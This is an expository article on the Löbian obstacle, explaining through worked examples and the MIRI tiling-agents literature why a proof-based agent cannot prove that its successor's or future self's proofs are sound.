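# The Löbian obstacle for an agent trusting its own future reasoning

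## Proof-based agents and Löb's theorem

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty for agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent can check any proof it is given, but if it is consistent, it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It therefore has trouble approving a plan that relies on proofs nobody has found yet. The obstacle is named after the logician Martin Löb, who published the underlying theorem in 1955. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 draft paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation then working on the mathematics of self-modifying AI.

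### What a theory can express about its own proofs

Here, a theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The agent's theory, T, must be at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, which covers addition, multiplication and proof by induction. For instance, Peano arithmetic proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and that there is no largest prime.

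None of these axioms refers to proofs, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to turn questions about proofs into questions about numbers by giving every formula and every proof a code number. A computer can check line by line whether a number n codes a correct proof of a formula φ, and T can verify the answer for any given n. "Some number codes a proof of φ in T" is then a statement of arithmetic, written □φ. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) means that some number codes a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in T. T proves this statement too, because such a proof exists and T can verify that its code number codes a proof of 2 + 2 = 4.

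A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. T refutes 0 = 1, so if T proved 0 = 1 it would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent theory in classical logic proves every statement, including 0 = 1. The consistency of T can therefore be expressed by the arithmetical statement ¬□(0 = 1), meaning that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

Soundness asks for more than consistency, namely that everything T proves is true. T cannot express this in a single sentence, because no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic. The nearest thing available is the soundness schema, an infinite family of statements with one member for each φ:

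□φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ").

Some instances of the schema are trivial. T proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4" because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When φ is this conjecture, the schema gives "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A mathematician who trusts T would accept this without having any opinion about the conjecture.

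### Löb's theorem

T cannot follow the mathematician here. Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

So T proves the Goldbach member of the schema only if it proves Goldbach's conjecture. Löb was answering Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. By the theorem it is, since the equivalence supplies □φ → φ for that sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* stresses a larger consequence. Everything Peano arithmetic proves is true of the numbers, but it can prove the formal version of this fact, □φ → φ, only in the trivial cases where it already proves φ.

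The proof of Löb's theorem adapts a well-known argument, which the Open Logic Project, an open-source logic textbook, uses to "prove" that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa ...". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional and its antecedent both hold, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. S is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because no arithmetical formula defines truth. Löb replaced truth with provability, and the step from "φ is provable" to "φ" then needs justification.

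The derivation relies on three facts about provability in T.

- (A) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- (B) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of a conditional and a proof of its first half, one can join them into a proof of the second half.
- (C) T proves □φ → □□φ. This is fact (A) again, now carried out inside T.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ, the lemma gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. The steps below slightly shorten the version in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. T proves each numbered line.

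1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from the left-to-right half of line 1, by (A).
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by (B).
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by (B) again.
5. □L → □□L, by (C).
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1.
10. □L, from line 9 by (A).
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

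Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, true or false, and show only that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The assumption is used once, at line 7, and that is enough to prove φ. Because the argument doesn't depend on whether φ is plausible, a theory that proved every instance of the soundness schema would prove every φ.

Arbital's *Löb's theorem* derives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a special case in a few lines. When φ is 0 = 1, the schema becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the consistency of T. If T proved its own consistency, it would prove this instance of the schema, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that found such a proof would learn that its theory was inconsistent.

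### One proof in hand, and all proofs at once

An agent that reasons in T can accept a theorem φ of T when given its proof. It can repeat the proof's steps and derive φ by its ordinary rules, without assuming that T is sound.

A slightly stronger claim also holds: for each particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof, then φ is a theorem and the conditional follows from it. If n does not, T can verify that by computation, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. But T generally cannot prove the single statement that covers all these cases, "for every n, if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ written out.

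An agent reasoning in T accepts the conclusion of any T-proof it sees, but it cannot assert that the conclusions of proofs it has not seen are true. It also has no grounds to deny this. If T is sound, every instance of the schema "if T proves φ, then φ" is true, and someone reasoning outside T who believes T is sound can recognize this.

The obvious repair, adding the whole soundness schema for T to T as new axioms, leaves the same problem in the stronger theory that results. That theory proves the soundness of T, and it is sound if T is. But Löb's theorem applies to it too, so it cannot prove the soundness schema for its own proofs, which include those that use the new axioms.

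### Agents that act on proofs

For a mathematician this is a curiosity about foundations. It becomes a practical matter for a proof-based agent, which takes an action only after proving that the action meets its goal or some stated standard. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, used the term for agents of this kind in a MIRI report. The exact statement that the agent must prove before it may act is its criterion of action. In the simplest case the agent has a goal G and may take action a only if T proves

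(the agent takes a) → G.

An agent might run the gates of a dam with the goal that water never comes over the top. Before it opens a gate by ten centimetres, it must prove from its model of the river that if it does, the water stays below the top. If it finds no acceptable proof, it takes a fallback, a default action such as leaving the gates where they are. This requirement is severe but attractive, because if the theory is sound and the river model is right, the agent never acts on a mistaken argument.

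Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when the agent reasons about another reasoner, but not while its proofs are only about the river's gates and water.

### The parent and the offspring

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe the problem in terms of a parent that builds an offspring. Suppose the dam agent is the parent, and the offspring is a new controller it can install. The offspring has the same goal G, reasons in the same theory T and follows the same criterion of action, but it might have better sensors or a faster proof search. Building it looks like an excellent idea, and a person who trusted the parent would presumably trust the offspring for the same reasons.

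To meet its own criterion, the parent must first prove that if it builds the offspring, G comes about. It knows the offspring's design but not which gate settings the offspring will choose, since that choice will depend on future readings and on proofs the parent has not found. Let B stand for "the offspring takes action b", where b is any action the offspring might choose based on a proof, and assume that the parent has separately proved the fallback harmless. The parent would like to reason as follows.

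1. The offspring takes b only if T proves that b achieves the goal. In symbols, B → □(B → G). The parent can read this off the design.
2. Suppose the offspring takes b. Then B.
3. So □(B → G), from lines 1 and 2.
4. So B → G, from line 3. **This inference needs the soundness schema.**
5. So G, from lines 2 and 4.

Everything except line 4 is ordinary logic. Line 4 goes from "it is provable that b achieves the goal" to "b achieves the goal". The general justification for this step is the instance of the schema in which φ is B → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves that instance only if it already proves B → G.

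For some actions, T does prove B → G, and in those cases the parent could avoid the obstacle by finding the proof itself. But it would then have to do the offspring's reasoning in advance for every action the offspring might take, which would remove most of the reason for building an offspring.

The remaining actions are those for which T has no proof of B → G, perhaps including opening every gate in the middle of a flood. The offspring will never take such an action, because it would need a proof and there is none. But the parent cannot establish from the design that the proof is missing. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so showing that there is a statement T does not prove would show that T is consistent, and a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. The parent therefore cannot rule out that its offspring will one day find a proof in T, the theory the parent also uses,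 that a disastrous action is safe.

The Löbian obstacle is that a proof-based agent cannot approve an action whose success depends on proofs in its own theory that it has not seen. The offspring is no less safe than the parent, and anyone who accepts that T is sound can carry out lines 1 to 5. The parent cannot, because it has to carry them out inside T. The argument also applies if the offspring is the same agent at a later time rather than a separate machine.

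The parent may build an offspring that reasons in a weaker theory if T proves the soundness schema for that theory, because line 4 then follows. The drawback is that the offspring can prove less than its parent.

### What the 2013 paper set out to do

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, is named for the pattern they wanted. An agent "tiles" if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in its goals, which approve others in turn, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They treated self-modification as a case of this, in which the AI that rewrites its code is the parent and the rewritten AI is the offspring. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that released the early draft, they refined the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, working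 with the mathematicians Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at the first. The paper is about 20,000 words long and written for mathematicians, and MIRI still lists it as a draft.

They offered the formalism to expose a difficulty in a setting simple enough to show exactly which inference fails, not as a design for a real AI. According to the abstract, which MIRI published in *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), technical methods can avoid the obstacle but only partly address the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. The formalism extends to deterministic environments that the agent knows incompletely. The extension to probabilities and expected utility is "very crude", and the abstract leaves open what basic decision criterion a self-modifying probabilistic agent should use.

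Two years later, MIRI defended using such models on similar grounds. Patrick LaVictoire wrote in an introductory note, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that Löb's theorem shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". He thought the theorem was most relevant where formal verification is involved or where researchers want clean proofs about model problems.

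The argument supports this narrower claim, not the broader one that every self-improving machine will run into Löb's theorem. Line 4 fails for a reasoner that requires proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. They add that Armstrong did not show that such agents tile.

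## Why tomorrow's self counts as a successor

The dam agent ran into the obstacle when it wanted to install a new controller. Even if it builds nothing and keeps running the gates with its current code, it will meet the same obstacle as soon as one of its plans depends on a decision it has yet to make. Researchers often have this case in mind when they write about parents and offspring. Demski notes in *Seeking Collaborators* that people usually imagine the predecessor and the successor as the same agent at different times. A successor is whatever will make the later decisions, whether a new machine, rewritten code or the same agent at the next time step.

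### The argument in premises

The case for treating tomorrow's self as a successor has four premises.

1. The agent approves an action only after proving a statement about the action's consequences.
2. The consequences of many actions depend on what the agent itself chooses later.
3. The agent cannot work out all of those later choices now.
4. The later self will act on proofs in T, the theory in which the agent reasons now.

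The agent must prove something about the consequences of its action today, and these depend on its later choices, so the proof must also cover those choices. The agent can't go through them one by one, so it needs a general statement about them. All it knows in general is that each choice will be based on a proof in T. To conclude that the consequences will be good, it needs "if tomorrow's self proves φ, then φ" for every φ that tomorrow's self might act on. Because tomorrow's self also reasons in T, these statements are instances of the soundness schema for T, and T proves only the instances whose φ it already proves.

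The argument requires only a deferral, an action that leaves a later choice to the agent's future reasoning instead of fixing it now. It therefore applies even when there is no second machine.

### Two registers and a seal

This example adapts one from a footnote in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft. An agent controls two registers, memory cells that each hold one whole number. Its goal is to set them to two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. The registers start empty, and a machine will read them on Tuesday night. A correct pair is worth 1 to the agent, empty registers are worth 1/2 because the machine then does nothing, and a wrong pair is worth 0 because it breaks the machine.

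On Monday the agent can seal the registers while they are empty, which guarantees 1/2. If it leaves them open, it can't seal them later, but Tuesday's self can spend the day searching for the numbers. Tuesday's self writes a pair only after proving in T that the pair is right, and otherwise leaves the registers empty. Under Monday's criterion of action, the agent may leave the registers open only if T proves that doing so is worth at least 1/2.

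Write C(x, y) for "x + y = 8 and x × y = 12". Monday's attempted proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose the agent leaves the registers open on Monday.
2. Tuesday's self then either leaves them empty or writes some pair x, y. The agent knows this from its description of the hardware.
3. If Tuesday's self leaves them empty, the result is worth 1/2, which is enough.
4. If Tuesday's self writes x, y, it has found a proof of C(x, y) in T. So □C(x, y). The agent can read this off its own code.
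5. So C(x, y). **Monday's proof stops here.**
6. So the pair is right, and the result is worth 1.
7. In both cases the result is worth at least 1/2, so the agent may leave the registers open.

Monday doesn't know which pair Tuesday's self will write, so line 5 has to hold for every pair. It needs the general statement

for all x and y, □C(x, y) → C(x, y).

T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so it also proves the conditional for 2 and 6. But a single wrong pair is enough to cause trouble. For example, 3 and 5 have the right sum, but their product is 15. T refutes C(3, 5), so the conditional "if T proves C(3, 5), then C(3, 5)" amounts to the claim that T does not prove C(3, 5). As with 0 = 1, this claim is equivalent to the consistency of T, which a consistent T cannot prove. Monday's self therefore cannot rule out that Tuesday's self will find a proof that 3 × 5 = 12 and write 3 and 5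 into the registers.

So the agent seals the registers and settles for 1/2, although Tuesday's self would soon have found 2 and 6 if the registers had stayed open.

With numbers this small, the agent can easily avoid the obstacle in two ways. It could find the pair on Monday, since only five pairs of whole numbers add up to 8 and their products are 0, 7, 12, 15 and 16. It would then have no reason to defer. Or it could have Tuesday's self write the two numbers only after checking that their sum is 8 and their product is 12. T can prove that this check never passes a wrong pair, so Monday's self could skip the step from □C(x, y) to C(x, y).

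The second way out works whenever a finite calculation can settle whether a choice is good, but many goals do not allow this. For example, a rule for operating the gates might have to keep the water below the top on every future day. The claim that it will do so covers infinitely many days, and Tuesday's self may be able to settle it only with a proof. The registers represent goals of this kind.

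### Unchanged code as one more option

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents a model in which a continuing agent has to justify staying as it is. The model starts from a proposal in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012).

In the usual model of an agent, the agent and its environment are separate things that exchange actions and observations. Orseau and Ring removed this separation in stages. They began with an agent whose policy, the program that picks its actions, outputs both an action and the policy that will run at the next step. The new policy may be the same as the old one, or differ only in having the latest observation written into it. They then let the environment overwrite the policy, and finally let the environment do the agent's computing as well. In the last version the designer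 chooses only the first policy, π₁, and the environment produces all the others. The value of a history of policies is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

The sum runs over every policy πₜ that might come next. The term ρ is the probability that the environment produces πₜ given the earlier policies, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight on time t. Tomorrow's version of the agent appears in this formula only as an output of the environment.

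Fallenstein and Soares kept this idea but reduced it to a single decision. Their agent makes one observation o and takes one action a. The action includes any outward movement, such as moving a robot arm, and the state in which the agent leaves its own memory and code. Every action is therefore a choice of successor. Leaving the code unchanged is one of the options, and the agent has to justify it like any other.

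They call the design of this agent a suggester-verifier architecture. The suggester is a capable program that the agent does not fully trust. It proposes an action a, together with a proof in T that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback),

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking a after observing o. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is correct. Otherwise it takes the fallback, which could be to do nothing. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, however unreliable the suggester is.

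Suppose action a will leave the agent running some policy π′, which has its own fallback, when the next observation arrives. To approve a, the agent can prove three things in T.

- The value of a is the average, over the possible next observations, of the value of what π′ does in response. (Fallenstein and Soares add a term for the chance that the agent's next behaviour is no longer a matter of observing and then acting.)
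- If the agent took a and then followed the new fallback, it would do at least as well as by taking the old fallback now.
- After every possible observation, π′ does at least as well as the new fallback.

In the register example, a is leaving the registers open, and its value is the value of whatever Tuesday's self does. The new fallback leaves the registers empty on Tuesday, which is worth 1/2, the same as sealing them on Monday. Monday's self can prove both facts from its description of the registers. It still has to prove that any pair Tuesday's self writes will be at least as good as leaving the registers empty, which is line 5 again.

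Fallenstein and Soares also show that, by Löb's theorem, T could prove the general step from proof to truth only if it already proved that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. The new fallback would then be the worst policy available. In the register example, T would have to prove that writing 3 and 5 is at least as good as writing nothing, which is false.

The difficulty arises because π′ reasons in T, as the agent's present policy does. How much the two policies differ does not matter, so an agent that cannot approve a rewritten version of itself for this reason cannot approve an unchanged version either.

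### The assumption built into AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It weighs every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The value of today's action depends on what AIXI will do afterwards, and its formula uses the best available action at every later step. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, AIXI assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility. If AIXI controlled the registers and knew the rules, it would value open registers at 1 on Monday, because the best action on Tuesday is to write 2 and 6. It would not need a proof about how Tuesday's search works.

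AIXI can make this assumption because it considers only computable environments. AIXI is not computable, so none of these environments can contain it, and no event inside them can change the rule by which it will choose tomorrow. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on, calls agents that are separate from their environment "dualistic".

The assumption limits even AIXI. Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent whose human operators will update it with new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI cannot predict such an update, though their own agent can in principle. They also warn that an agent may tend towards very risky behaviour if it doesn't recognise that outside forces can alter its computer or memory.

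A physical agent is less justified in making this assumption, because a program running on a machine produces Tuesday's choice, and whether that choice is good is a question of fact. A proof-based agent cannot settle the question by adding an axiom that its future proofs are always right. Fallenstein and Soares explain that one can write down a theory with such an axiom, but it is inconsistent, so an agent using it would approve even writing 3 and 5.

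### "Nothing has changed"

A natural reply is that Tuesday's self is not a successor, because it has the same code, goal and theory as Monday's self. People don't check their own reasoning every night before they go to sleep, so it seems odd to require an agent that acted on proofs in T on Monday to find a further proof before it relies on the same code on Tuesday.

This is right if the agent only has to keep running. Suppose the dam agent's only criterion is that today's gate setting will keep today's water below the top, and it checks this each morning. It needs no theorem about tomorrow, because it will check again tomorrow. Such an agent could run for years without Löb's theorem affecting it.

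The reply fails when today's act is good only if tomorrow's choice is good. On Monday the agent gives up the seal, and whether that was acceptable depends on what Tuesday's self writes. Keeping the same code helps with line 4, because the agent knows on Monday which rule Tuesday's self will follow, but not with line 5, which concerns whether what T proves is true. At nine o'clock on Monday, the agent can't prove in general that whatever it proves by ten will be true. The same problem arises for any proof the agent hasn't seen, regardless of who finds it or when.

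Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework raises. They suggest that the agent's identity might lie in its first policy, its utility function or the weights it puts on different times, but they leave the question open. No answer to it would supply line 5. *Embedded Agency* similarly says that the future self "is not privileged" and is one more part of the environment. On this view, building a successor that shares one's goals is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same.

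*A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that an agent can fail to trust later agents even when they closely resemble it. In the model, each agent in an endless sequence can continue, quit or explode. If an agent continues, its payoff depends on what the next agent does. The best outcome is for all of them to continue, but quitting is better than continuing towards an explosion. Every agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, goes through a list of actions and payoffs in a fixed order, and takes the first action for which it can prove the listed payoff.

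Suppose the next agent's list begins with exploding. That agent will look for a proof that exploding yields a high payoff, find none, and move on. The present agent cannot prove that this will happen, because if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, the next agent would find such a proof and explode. The present agent therefore cannot prove that continuing is safe. If its own list includes a payoff low enough for quitting to qualify, it quits, even though the next agent would never have exploded.

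The same post describes a case in which trust succeeds. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that every agent in the sequence considers continuing first, with a suitable payoff. If it also proved that they all continue, each agent would find the proof it was looking for and would continue. So "if it is provable that they all continue, then they all continue" is itself provable, and Löb's theorem, which usually blocks self-trust, turns this into a proof that they all continue. But the result depends on the order in which the agents consider their options, and the post concludes that such arguments are not a robust foundation for trusting oneself.

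One could also change what the agent has to prove. A commenter on Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) suggested that the parent need only prove that its offspring will never act without a proof of safety in T, and will never build anything that lacks this restriction. Monday can prove the corresponding fact about Tuesday, since line 4 already supplies most of the proof. But this replaces the original criterion for acting, that the registers will end up empty or right, with the requirement only that Tuesday's self will follow a rule. Someone who believes that T is sound will think the rule is enough, but the agent has no proof in T that it is.

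A designer could instead make carrying on unchanged the default, which needs no proof. On Monday, the agent would then leave the registers open unless it could prove that sealing them is at least as good. No such proof exists if T is sound, because Tuesday's self will find the right pair. The agent would therefore leave the registers open and do well, but it would not have established that this was safe. Its designer assumed that when choosing the default. Gödel machines have a default of this kind. They are Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Other designs apply separate rules to internal and external actions.

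### Deciding or predicting everything today

An agent could try to avoid deferral by settling every later choice now. For the registers, this means finding the pair on Monday. When the later choice depends on new observations, the agent needs a table that gives its response to each one. A dam with 10 possible gate positions and 20 possible river readings has 10²⁰ such tables. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem for a related proposal, in which an agent chooses all its reactions in advance from a state of ignorance. The space of reactions is much larger than the space of actions, and the earlier, less capable self would have to search it.

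Someone making a long plan usually settles some details now and trusts their future self with the rest. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with a person driving to an unfamiliar city, who may choose the route beforehand but does not plan each step they will take after arriving.

Prediction is a more promising way to escape the argument. Tuesday's self is a program, and Monday's self has its code. If Monday's self runs that code and it outputs 2 and 6, T can prove both that Tuesday's self will write 2 and 6 and that these numbers are right. The agent then doesn't need the step from □C(x, y) to C(x, y), so the obstacle doesn't arise.

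If Monday's self simulates Tuesday's self directly, it has to do all of Tuesday's thinking. A search that would take ten hours on Tuesday takes about ten hours to simulate on the same hardware. If Tuesday's self will also have new information, Monday's self must run the search for every observation that Tuesday's self might make. Tuesday's self then only carries out a decision that Monday's self has already made.

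Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, an agent should not have to know exactly what its successor will do. As *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* explains, if a parent can prove which action its child will take, the child is hardly smarter than the parent. The parent may verify from the child's design, for instance, that the child's motors move only after it has received a valid proof, but it may not simulate the child to find out which movement it will make.

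In the formalism, this becomes a rule about how the parent may refer to the child's actions. The parent may use statements of the form "for every action b, if the child takes b, then …", but it may not single out the action the child will take. *Vingean reflection*, an explanatory page on the Alignment Forum, includes the agent itself among the systems an agent may have to reason about in this way. Its example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible games, and this justified their belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively toward that goal.

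Standard Bayesian decision theory has trouble representing an agent that trusts its future self without being able to predict what that self will do. *Embedded Agency* points out that the theory assumes an agent already knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Such an agent can always predict its future self, because knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing which policy that self will follow.

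The Vingean principle makes the argument about Monday and Tuesday harder to avoid. Monday's proof follows the principle because it covers every pair x, y that Tuesday's self might write, without determining which one it will write. The proof therefore needs the general form of line 5, which T cannot prove.

### Changing the theory or the standard of proof

A parent may be able to build an offspring that reasons in a weaker theory. A continuing agent could do the same only by giving up some of its own axioms overnight, so that on Monday it could trust the weaker reasoner it would be on Tuesday. Learning new axioms doesn't help. If Tuesday's theory extends Monday's theory T, a proof on Monday that Tuesday's theory is sound would also show that T is sound.

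The demand for proof is easier to question. Another commenter on the *Walkthrough* compared limits on computing time with hidden cards in poker. A poker player who cannot see the other hands still tries to maximise expected winnings. In the same way, the commenter argued, an agent that lacks the time to work out every consequence should assign probabilities to the results of calculations it has not done. On Monday such an agent could assign a tiny probability to Tuesday's self proving something false, and leave the registers open.

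Fallenstein and Soares concede that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about its environment through formal logic. They defend the model because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use it when they want very high confidence in some property of a future version's code. This defence applies to a continuing agent that is about to give up a safe option and wants near certainty about its own program, but not to most everyday deferrals, for which an agent may reasonably accept a lower standard than proof.

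## Trusting one's own stored conclusions

Any agent that reasons for long builds on conclusions it reached earlier, usually without rechecking their proofs. The agent couldn't vouch for those proofs before it found them, and now it has to decide how it may use their results. Whether Löb's theorem gets in the way depends on what the agent kept from its earlier reasoning.

### A proof, a sentence and a record

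Suppose that on Monday the dam agent proves a statement φ from its model of the river: if the inflow never exceeds 300 cubic metres per second, a certain rule for operating the gates will keep the water below the top of the dam on every future day. Finding the million-line proof takes ten hours. On Wednesday the agent wants to use φ.

If the agent kept the full proof, it can check the million lines and derive φ again. This is usually much faster than the original search, because the agent only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. But checking still takes time, and storing the proof takes memory.

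The agent may instead have kept only the sentence φ and placed it among its working beliefs, which later proofs can use as steps without further argument. If its model guarantees an inflow below 300, the agent concludes from φ that the rule is safe.

Alternatively, the agent may have kept only a record, such as a log entry that reads "Monday: found a proof of φ in T". This entry is about the agent's past, not the river. If the agent accepts the entry as accurate, it can infer that a proof of φ exists (□φ), but it needs the conditional □φ → φ to conclude φ.

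T does prove this particular conditional, because Monday's proof was correct and so T proves φ. But the obvious way to prove the conditional is to prove φ first, which doesn't help an agent that has lost the proof. A general rule for passing from □φ to φ for any φ would help, but that rule is the soundness schema. So the agent can continue its work on Wednesday if it kept only the sentence, but not if it kept only the record, even though the record includes where the sentence came from.

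### Checking one particular proof

Let p be the stored proof. T proves "if p is a proof of φ, then φ", as it does for any particular candidate proof. If p is a proof of φ, then φ follows from its lines. If it is not, a finite computation finds the mistake, and the implication holds trivially.

Trusting p this way saves no work, because the agent has to check p to find out which case applies. Even if it somehow knew that p was correct, the proof of the conditional would consist of p with a line added at the end, so the agent would derive φ before reaching the conditional and wouldn't need it.

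The result for one specified proof also doesn't extend to the claim that some proof exists. T can carry out the argument by cases itself, so it proves "for every p, T proves that if p is a proof of φ, then φ". If the agent could drop the words "T proves that", it would have □φ → φ.

Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind always allows this step. In his example, T proves, by the two cases, that for every number g, the statement "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. If T could then conclude that no g codes such a proof, it would prove its own consistency. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether someone could design a theory that permits the step, and this argument rules it out.

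Every instance of a general statement can be provable even when the statement itself is not. Weaver notes that a calculation could confirm for each n that the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s, although no single reason covers every n. The agent's position is stranger, because it has proved that every instance is provable and still cannot assert the general statement.

### The assistant's report

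Weaver describes two situations, both adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which this limitation hinders an agent that seems to know everything it needs. In the first, which he calls naturalistic trust, a machine M may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and alerts M when it has proved A. When the alert arrives, M learns that A is provable, because it knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the theory, but it cannot infer A. According to Weaver, M has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

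An agent that reads its own log is in the same position as M, with Monday's self in place of the assistant and the log entry in place of the alert. Having written the entry itself doesn't help the agent, because M already had perfect knowledge of how its assistant reasons. Wednesday's self can check the proof if Monday's self kept it, but may have to repeat the ten-hour search if Monday's self deleted it to save space.

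Weaver's further claim that nothing short of a line-by-line account of the proof could convince M is too strong for some theories, including Peano arithmetic. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, and by a standard theorem of logic, Peano arithmetic proves the soundness schema for any finite list of its own axioms. Suppose T is Peano arithmetic and the log entry also lists the axioms that Monday's proof used. On Wednesday the agent can prove "if these axioms prove φ, then φ", and the length of this argument depends on the axioms and on φ, not on the length of Monday's proof. It can then infer φ from the log without seeing the million lines.

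The finite list is a weaker theory than T, so the agent is again trusting a reasoner weaker than itself. This works for past proofs because the agent knows by Wednesday which axioms it used on Monday, but on Monday it doesn't know which axioms its later proofs will need.

### A proof too long to write out

In the second situation, reflective trust, there is no assistant. M proves that A is provable, and it may even have a procedure that would produce a proof of A, but the proof is too long for M ever to produce.

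The two-case argument gives an example. Let σ be the statement that T has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a finite calculation would settle σ. T has a short proof of □σ, by cases. If σ is true, the calculation proves it. If σ is false, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including σ. But the direct proof of σ checks every one of those strings, which no physical computer could finish, so the agent can easily prove that σ is provable without being able to carry out the proof.

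The agent would log this result as "proved that T proves σ". Better record-keeping would not have helped, because the agent never had a proof of σ to store. It also has no list of the axioms such a proof would use.

Weaver's first remedy for both situations is to let the agent take any action on a proof of □A that it could take on a proof of A. This would not change what the agent can infer.

### Reusing a lemma

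An agent that keeps φ among its working beliefs doesn't need any of this. Suppose that on Wednesday it derives ψ from φ and the axioms of T. Putting Monday's million lines in front of Wednesday's would give a proof of ψ from the axioms alone. Storing φ therefore shortens the work but doesn't let the agent prove anything that wasn't already provable in T. The agent used φ itself as a premise, not "I proved φ" or "whatever I prove is true".

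An agent also relies on its stored conclusions whenever it checks a long proof. By line 900,000, it is relying on lines that it verified much earlier and is not looking at now. *Content Preservation* (1993), by the philosopher Tyler Burge, begins with Descartes's version of this observation, that in a long deduction we know the last link connects with the first, although we only remember having gone through the links between them.

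Burge distinguishes memory that preserves a conclusion from memory that serves as evidence for it. *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (Christensen and Kornblith, 1997) quotes at length a passage in which he writes that memory supplies "the propositions that serve as links in the demonstration itself", not propositions about memory, the reasoner or the past. All reasoning that takes time relies on memory in this way, but only some of it uses premises about memory, such as "I remember proving this, and my memory is reliable".

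Burge calls memory "purely preservative" when it only keeps a proposition available. A belief's warrant is whatever entitles someone to hold it, and Malmgren (2006) explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that purely preservative memory passes on whatever warrant the earlier self had, without strengthening or weakening it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge thinks reasoners need this kind of memory because without it they would have to reacquire the warrant for a step each time they used it, and reasoning over time would be impossible.

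In the dam agent's case, a sentence among its working beliefs is preserved, and a log entry is evidence. Burge was asking whether a justification that depends on memory can still be independent of sense experience, but his distinction also separates the stored conclusions that are subject to the Löbian difficulty from those that are not. The difficulty arises for the log entry because it gives the agent a premise about its own past proofs, from which the agent must infer a statement about the river. The preserved sentence is already about the river, so the agent can use it without that inference.

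Christensen and Kornblith doubt that the distinction can support Burge's argument. They ask what deep difference there could be between relying on a process and relying on a premise that the process is reliable. For a proof-based agent, the difference is large. If the process works as intended, it adds only sentences that T already proves. Adding the premise that all the agent's proofs are sound, including those that use this premise, would make its theory inconsistent.

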